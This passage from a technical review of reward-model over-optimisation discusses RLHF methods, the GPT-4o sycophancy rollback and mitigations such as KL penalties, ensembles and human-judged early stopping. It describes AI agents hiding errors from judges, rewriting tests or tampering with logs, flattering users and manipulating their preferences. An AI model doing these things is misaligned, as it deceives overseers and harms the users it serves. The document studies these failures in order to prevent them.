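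In the multi-turn version, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, and the reward was the average of these scores. The reward model could now detect that the policy was repeating itself, but MindEval scores again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing. Several of the same habits also returned, such as packing many questions into one reply.

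This experiment shows that longer training conversations do not correct the flaws in a reward model. It does not test a reward model fitted to comparisons of whole conversations, which might have learned how much repetition matters to people. Even that model would fail to detect repetition across separate conversations, just as the gold judge failed to detect that stories had identical opening lines. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

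### Reading regret into the ratings

People who rate an unfinished piece of work may already be guessing how it will turn out. The regret model of preference allows for this by comparing each step with the best alternative. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a training method called RePO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO) and scores a step of an answer as

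α × [log(π / π₀) at this step + average of log(π / μ) over the later steps]

where π, π₀ and μ are the probabilities that three policies give to the text: the one in training, the starting one, and the one that originally wrote the answer. DPO uses only the first term. The second reduces the score if the policy in training would be unlikely to continue as the author did. RePO therefore judges a step by how its author actually went on, whereas the original regret model assumes the best possible continuation.

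RePO usually beat DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected score of 36.6% after RePO and 23.9% after DPO. KTO, an older method based on people's aversion to losses, scored 34.7%, and it beat RePO by 30.4% to 27.1% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. KTO does not use regret, yet it did about as well as RePO. The training preferences also came from an automated procedure or, in mathematics, from checking the answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether people judge by regret.

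One experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from easier learning. The researchers cut the endings off correct mathematics solutions and added 30,000 training pairs in which the complete solution beat the truncated one. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised DPO's accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7% but left RePO's almost unchanged, at about 80%. Apparently, RePO's design already favoured complete solutions, while DPO needed extra data to learn this preference. RePO's main results are final benchmark scores without proxy scores, so they do not measure over-optimisation, and none of the tests involves a long conversation.

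### Rating advice after the outcome

A trainer can remove the need for raters to guess about the future, instead of modelling their guesses. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that give advice, where the value of a reply depends on what the user does next. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely says that a cheap television has it. If the shopper rates the reply before buying, the false claim scores better than the truth, because the rating depends on the shopper's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the reply has changed that prediction.

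Their remedy, hindsight simulation, has four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a user, who may be simulated.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying one of three products or none.
3. A second language model simulates what happens, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. The rater sees this outcome and only then compares the two conversations.

The simulator does not read the chatbot's sales talk when it works out the outcome, so flattering descriptions no longer help.

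The true utility in these tests was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the user's requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the user paid $800 and the cheapest suitable product cost $600, the utility would be 0.75. When a 7-billion-parameter chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero, but both rose when it was trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

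This measures over-optimisation in a way that the usual gold-reward method cannot. The ratings that the reward model was meant to predict went up while users' outcomes got worse, so the judgments were at least partly at fault. However, a language model acted as the rater throughout training, and the curves show its satisfaction ratings, not the learned reward model's score.

Real people took part only in the final test. Two hundred participants shopped with one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot.

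| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no difference between these chatbots.

The effects of medical or career advice are harder to simulate than whether a television has 8K, and errors in the simulator can still do harm. For example, if the simulator consistently overrates extended warranties, the chatbot will learn to sell them. A single lucky outcome can also mislead a rater, as it could in the comparisons of gambles, though a simulator can show several possible outcomes of the same decision. The rater may still judge the episode by its most intense moment and its end.

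### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It began releasing the update on 24 April and knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was behaving badly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

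The update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with other changes that had each looked beneficial, such as new uses of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably amplified the effect, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish separate tests of each change.

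Before release, the update did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people liked a reply when they read it. The testers' unease, which was not quantified, was the only independent evidence.

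OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later account, it said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. Neither account includes proxy and gold scores during training. The episode is consistent with over-optimisation of user approval, but the change in the mix of rewards could have caused it without an unusual amount of optimisation.

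### What the judge cannot see

Judging a task at the end does not help if the judge sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case, using the example of an agent that installs software while a person reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log does not mention a program, the person cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

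Suppose an agent's attempts to install a program succeed half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, a hidden failure is worth −5 because it takes time to discover, and skipping the program is worth 0. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides errors, so the value a judge gives a log with no errors depends on how likely the judge thinks it is that the agent hid a failure.

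| Agent's behaviour | True average value | Apparent value if the judge suspects a hidden failure at 10% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

Training on the trusting person's judgments teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, the agent scores higher by being honest only if the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 60%.

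A judge can also be too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, the judge may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that nobody wants, just to prove it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. Their term for gaining approval by making people overestimate the result is deceptive inflation. They prove that if the events fully determine what the judge sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of the two, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

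A preference model that includes the judge's beliefs about unseen events can help here. When the researchers trained agents on four versions of the installation problem, ordinary training failed in all four, while this model led to the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined which reward was correct. When two different events produce the same log, comparisons can reveal only an average of their values, however many are collected. The method also requires knowing what the judge believes, which is easy only in a toy problem. The experiments were small simulations that did not train language models or produce over-optimisation curves.

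Long tasks widen the gap, because an agent may take thousands of steps that no person reads. Wang and colleagues describe a class of exploits in which agents tamper with the logs or rewrite the tests meant to check their work. The analysis of hidden errors does not cover agents that report on their own results, though many do. For long tasks, a trainer should therefore give judges records that the agent cannot edit, and have someone repeat a sample of the checks.

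### When the conversation changes the judge

Long conversations can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward that depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100.

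If leaving Bob alone scores 0, a system that plans one step ahead will leave him alone. Over two steps, converting him and leaving him alone score the same. Planning further ahead favours manipulation, because converting him scores a total of 100 over three steps and 800 over ten.

Planning further ahead can also weaken a system's incentive to influence people. Clickbait raises a reader's interest today but damages trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure over-optimisation, but it bears directly on plans to reward long-term satisfaction, because a system may raise satisfaction by making users easier to satisfy instead of serving them well.

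Adding a missing fact to the reward model's input solved the key task, but adding Bob's state of mind would not solve this problem. The model could then predict perfectly how Bob would rate each action before and after his conversion, but someone would still have to decide whether to use his earlier or later ratings. Rating a conversation at its end means judging it by the preferences the person has by then, so the system may gain by changing those preferences. Using only the initial preferences can hold people to views they would have outgrown.

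Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy it accepts is doing nothing.

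## Limiting how far a policy can exploit the reward model

Developers usually limit exploitation with the KL penalty, whose strength is β. The policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty gives each output y the probability

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the output's probability under the starting policy, r(y) is its proxy reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rearranging the objective. For any policy π,

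average reward − β × KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π\*.

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain bad answer with probability 0.001. The reward model mistakenly scores it 10 and correctly scores every other answer 2. At β = 1, the bad answer's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or 22.0, and the other answers' combined weight is 0.999 × e², or 7.4. The bad answer's probability therefore rises to about 75%. At β = 2, the weights are 0.15 and 2.72, and the probability is about 5%.

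The bad answer's rarity gives the policy only limited protection. The answer takes more than half the probability once β falls below roughly (score gap) / log(1/p), where p is its starting probability. Here the threshold is 8/6.9, or 1.16. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would only halve, to 0.58.

Average accuracy hardly reflects such an error. If the bad answer's true reward is 0, the reward model misranks only the 0.2% of random pairs that contain it, yet at β = 1 the average true reward falls from 2 to 0.5. A reward model that gets every ranking wrong, but only by a little, can do much less harm. If it scores half the answers 1.9 when their true reward is 2.1, and the other half 2.1 when their true reward is 1.9, the average true reward at the same β falls only from 2 to 1.99.

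The formula describes the policy that training would produce if it found the optimum. A real policy learns from the outputs it samples, and it may never sample an error that occurs once in a billion outputs.

### What a KL penalty can stop

In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

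If reward errors are heavy-tailed, even a very small divergence from the starting policy allows severe exploitation. Suppose the starting policy's chance of producing an error larger than t is 1/t³. A new policy could raise the chance of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100. This adds more than 10 to the average proxy reward with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 outputs adds the same amount with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all outputs stay the same, so quality hardly changes. If the errors were light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, either policy would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

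Kwa and colleagues proved in general that, with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy reaches any chosen average reward within any KL limit, however small. Light-tailed errors cause no such failure if they are independent of quality, but light tails are not enough without that independence. In one of their examples, errors are large for ordinary outputs and absent for exceptional ones. The top scores then go to ordinary outputs with large errors, so selecting strongly for high scores never picks the exceptional ones.

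They also searched for token sequences that an open reward model would overrate. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A KL penalty would easily prevent that exploit, though a stronger search might find one that needs less divergence for the same gain.

KL divergence also does not show what has changed in the policy. In the chatbot example, the policy that gives the bad answer 75% of the time is only 4.6 nats from its starting point, a divergence that best-of-n reaches at about 270 draws. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues makes the same point about flattery, which a policy can adopt with little increase in divergence.

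### Predicting which failures will grow

The formula for the optimum can also show which failures a given reward model will encourage. When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so training multiplies the probability of a type of behaviour by about

1 + (its average reward − the average reward of all behaviour)/β

A failure therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if successes score higher still.

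*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on simulated robots. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers, and a reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight camera frames. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward was instead the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

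The usual checks would have missed the problem. Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time overall, because most failed attempts accomplished little and scored low, but it ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. A gold score based on task success would also have missed the problem, because it would have risen throughout training.

In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes, and it chose between them by position. The main alternative to stacking the wrong cube was therefore stacking the right one, so Luo and colleagues compared the averages for those two outcomes instead. They also tested a repair in which, after each attempt, they moved the objects that the instruction did not mention back to their original places in the simulator, rendered the frames again and had Robometer score the new frames.

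| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing behaviour | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The comparison of averages correctly predicted whether training would amplify wrong-object failures in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. Gentler optimisation only slowed the growth in these failures. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, and to 10.8% after training on the re-rendered scores.

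The check needs between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, while one training run uses 5,040. But someone has to think of the failure in advance and label the attempts that show it. The approximation also becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, when the highest scores matter more than the averages. In one set of runs, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and success fell.

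### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores can reduce the effect of each mistake. In the chatbot example, a second model that correctly gives the bad answer 0 would lower the answer's average score from 10 to 5. At β = 1, the answer would then have a probability of 2% instead of 75%. Averaging doesn't help if both models make the same mistake and give the answer 10.

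*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea with the gold-reward method and combined it with cautious rules such as training on the ensemble's lowest score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports that averaging alone brought little improvement in those tests. Also in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before they are fitted to preferences, but that some failures still got high scores from every member.

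Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse these shared errors. If each of J reward models has error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging four reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models cuts the variance only to 0.625 of a single model's, the same reduction as 1.6 independent models would give. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. In an audit of real reward models, four reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

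Trainers sometimes treat disagreement between reward models as a warning, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model gives long answers 2 points too many. Accurate models would produce the same scores if long answers really were 2 points better, so the trainer needs outside evidence about quality to tell the two cases apart.

The measured benefit was modest. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems and used five reward models to pick one. Picking by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than picking by a single model's score, with an uncertainty interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate weighting rules, including taking the minimum, did no better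 than averaging.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The trainer can also keep refitting the reward model to comparisons of the current policy's outputs, which fixed the Pong policy in 2017. Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning to estimate the gain. Here β is the coefficient in that law, not the strength of the KL penalty. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, its gold score is

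k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Splitting the training into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, where the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, four rounds would add another 2.48. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.24 in this example. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add up from round to round. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

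*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports a four-round test in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The improvement flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

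The best results came from fitting each reward model to all the comparisons so far and resetting the policy to its starting point every round. More data was only part of the reason, because reward models fitted to just the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse.

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This result is compatible with the estimate of Gao and colleagues, which divides a fixed distance into short rounds, because these policies trained for 6,000 steps in every round, long enough to over-optimise each time. A trainer who wants to continue from the last policy should therefore end each round before the gold score falls.

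### Reward models that label their own training data

Collecting new human comparisons takes time, so two methods from 2026 update the reward model during policy training without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as input. These are the internal values the policy computes while processing a response. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It then retrains only the small part of the reward model that converts its representation of a response into a score.

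On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 34.5% after length correction, compared with 28.4% for one trained on a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states helped only with retraining, and without it the policy's score fell to 24.4%.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. The method uses responses that score well above this average as positive training examples and those well below it as negative ones. At first it ignores responses near the average, but it includes more of them as training continues. The method raised the reward model's average accuracy on six tests from 76.0% to 77.3%, compared with 76.4% after further training on existing comparisons.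 A new policy trained with the improved reward model scored 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original.

Both methods can make large errors worse, because the labels come from the reward model's own scores. In the chatbot example, the bad answer scores 10, so it becomes the preferred example and retraining pushes its score higher. The gains probably come from sharpening distinctions that the reward model already got mostly right. Huang and colleagues' policies did better on benchmarks despite moving further from the starting policy, which suggests some resistance to over-optimisation. Neither paper plots gold scores as optimisation increases, so the results do not show where quality would peak. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

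### Squashing the scores into a fixed range

A trainer can also limit how high any score can go, for example by replacing each score r with 1/(1 + e^(c−r)), where c is a reference score. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers in 2025 called such transformations reward shaping, but the transformations do not meet the conditions of the shaping theorem and can change which behaviour is best.

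With scores between 0 and 1, the KL-penalised optimum can never raise one output's probability relative to another's by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Setting c to 2 in the chatbot example gives the ordinary answers a score of 0.5 and the bad answer 0.9997, so at β = 1 the bad answer gets only 0.16% of the probability. Some of this protection comes from shrinking all the scores, which makes the same β a stronger penalty. At β = 0.05, the bad answer would get about 96%.

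Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward rules out the failure caused by heavy tails but can introduce another error. Their example is a trading agent that ignores huge gains and losses because its rewards are clipped. Capping rewards can also change which choice is best. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 3 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 8. The gamble is better, with an average of 4. If the trainer caps rewards at 5, the gamble averages 2.5 and the certain reward becomes the better choice.

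When each chatbot answer has one fixed score, squashing the scores doesn't change the order of the answers. The highest-scoring answer still ranks first even if its score is a mistake, so squashing protects the policy only when combined with a KL penalty or early stopping.

### Combining these limits with a history-dependent model

The measures differ in whether they correct errors or only limit the damage, and most do nothing about mistakes made by the judges.

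| Measure | Model error | Judgment error | Use with a history-dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Measure divergence over whole trajectories |
| Ensemble | Reduces errors that the members do not share | No effect if all members learn from the same judges | Include models with different kinds of memory |
| New human comparisons | Correct errors on the policy's new behaviour | Help only if the judges are better informed | Show an event and its consequence in the same clip |
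| Self-labelled updates | May correct small errors | No effect | Score whole trajectories before labelling them |
| Bounded scores | Limit the effect of large errors | Limit the effect of large errors | Bound the total score, not each step's reward |

A KL penalty needs particular care on long tasks because small reward errors accumulate. A mistaken bonus of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 over 100 steps, as large as the mistaken score in the chatbot example.

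None of these measures can give the reward model information it lacks. In the key task, every member of a Markovian ensemble would make the same error, and retraining would not remove it.

Adding a history-aware model to the ensemble could help, depending on how the trainer combines the scores. Suppose one trajectory stays in the key zone for five steps, and another fetches the key and then spends ten steps in the treasure zone. The Markovian model fitted earlier scores them 16.67 and 6.67, while a perfect history-aware model scores them 0 and 10. Averaging the two models' scores gives both trajectories 8.33, but taking the lower score for each gives 0 and 6.67, which ranks them correctly. However, taking the lower score also discourages good behaviour that either model underrates.

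The check that Luo and colleagues ran before training can also compare the two kinds of model. The starting policy from the earlier best-of-n example succeeds 5% of the time, goes to the treasure without the key 20% of the time and lingers in the key zone 0.1% of the time. Its average Markovian score is 1.02. Going to the treasure without the key scores 3.33 and lingering scores 16.67, both above the average, so the check predicts that both failures will become more common, along with the successes. Under the perfect history-aware reward, the average is 0.5 and both failures score 0, so both should become less common.

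If the policy uses the reward model's hidden state as its memory, retraining the reward model can also change what the numbers in that state represent, and the policy's learned responses to them would then be wrong. Restarting the policy after each retraining avoids this, and was also the most reliable choice in the four-round experiment.

The bound on scores should apply to the judgment of the whole trajectory. Let J_t be the model's judgment after step t and S the squashing function. If the reward for step t is S(J_t) − S(J_(t−1)), the step rewards add up to the squashed final judgment minus a constant. Squashing each step's reward separately would make the total depend on how the model divides the reward between steps.

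### Stopping on fresh human judgments

To decide when to stop, a trainer can follow the advice of Luo and colleagues and monitor outcomes with measurements that are independent of the reward. Where no simulator or answer key can provide them, people have to. A workable rule would be:

1. Save the policy at evenly spaced values of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Treat the starting policy as the best so far.
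2. At each saved point, ask people to compare the new policy with the best so far on about 800 new prompts or tasks, without telling them which is which. Choose people who did not label the training data. Let them see whole conversations or episodes, with the outcome where possible, and give them more time than the original labellers had.
3. If the new policy wins clearly more than half the comparisons, make it the best so far and continue training.
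4. If two saved policies in a row fail to do this, stop and keep the best so far.
5. Stop at once if a serious failure becomes more common, whatever the overall preference.

With 800 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. A new policy that wins 452 of them, or 56.5%, is clearly better, while one that wins 408, or 51%, may not be. If the true win rate is 55%, this test will detect the improvement about 80% of the time. Policies saved close together will rarely differ that much, so the saved points should be spaced well apart. Each check takes a little over an hour of human work at five seconds per comparison, or 40 hours at three minutes.

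The trainer should keep these judgments out of the reward model's training data. If the trainer does refit the reward model on them, the next check needs new prompts and new judgments. Even without a refit, choosing the policy that did best in several checks favours one that was partly lucky. So before release, a different group of people should compare the chosen policy with the starting policy on prompts that none of the earlier checks used.
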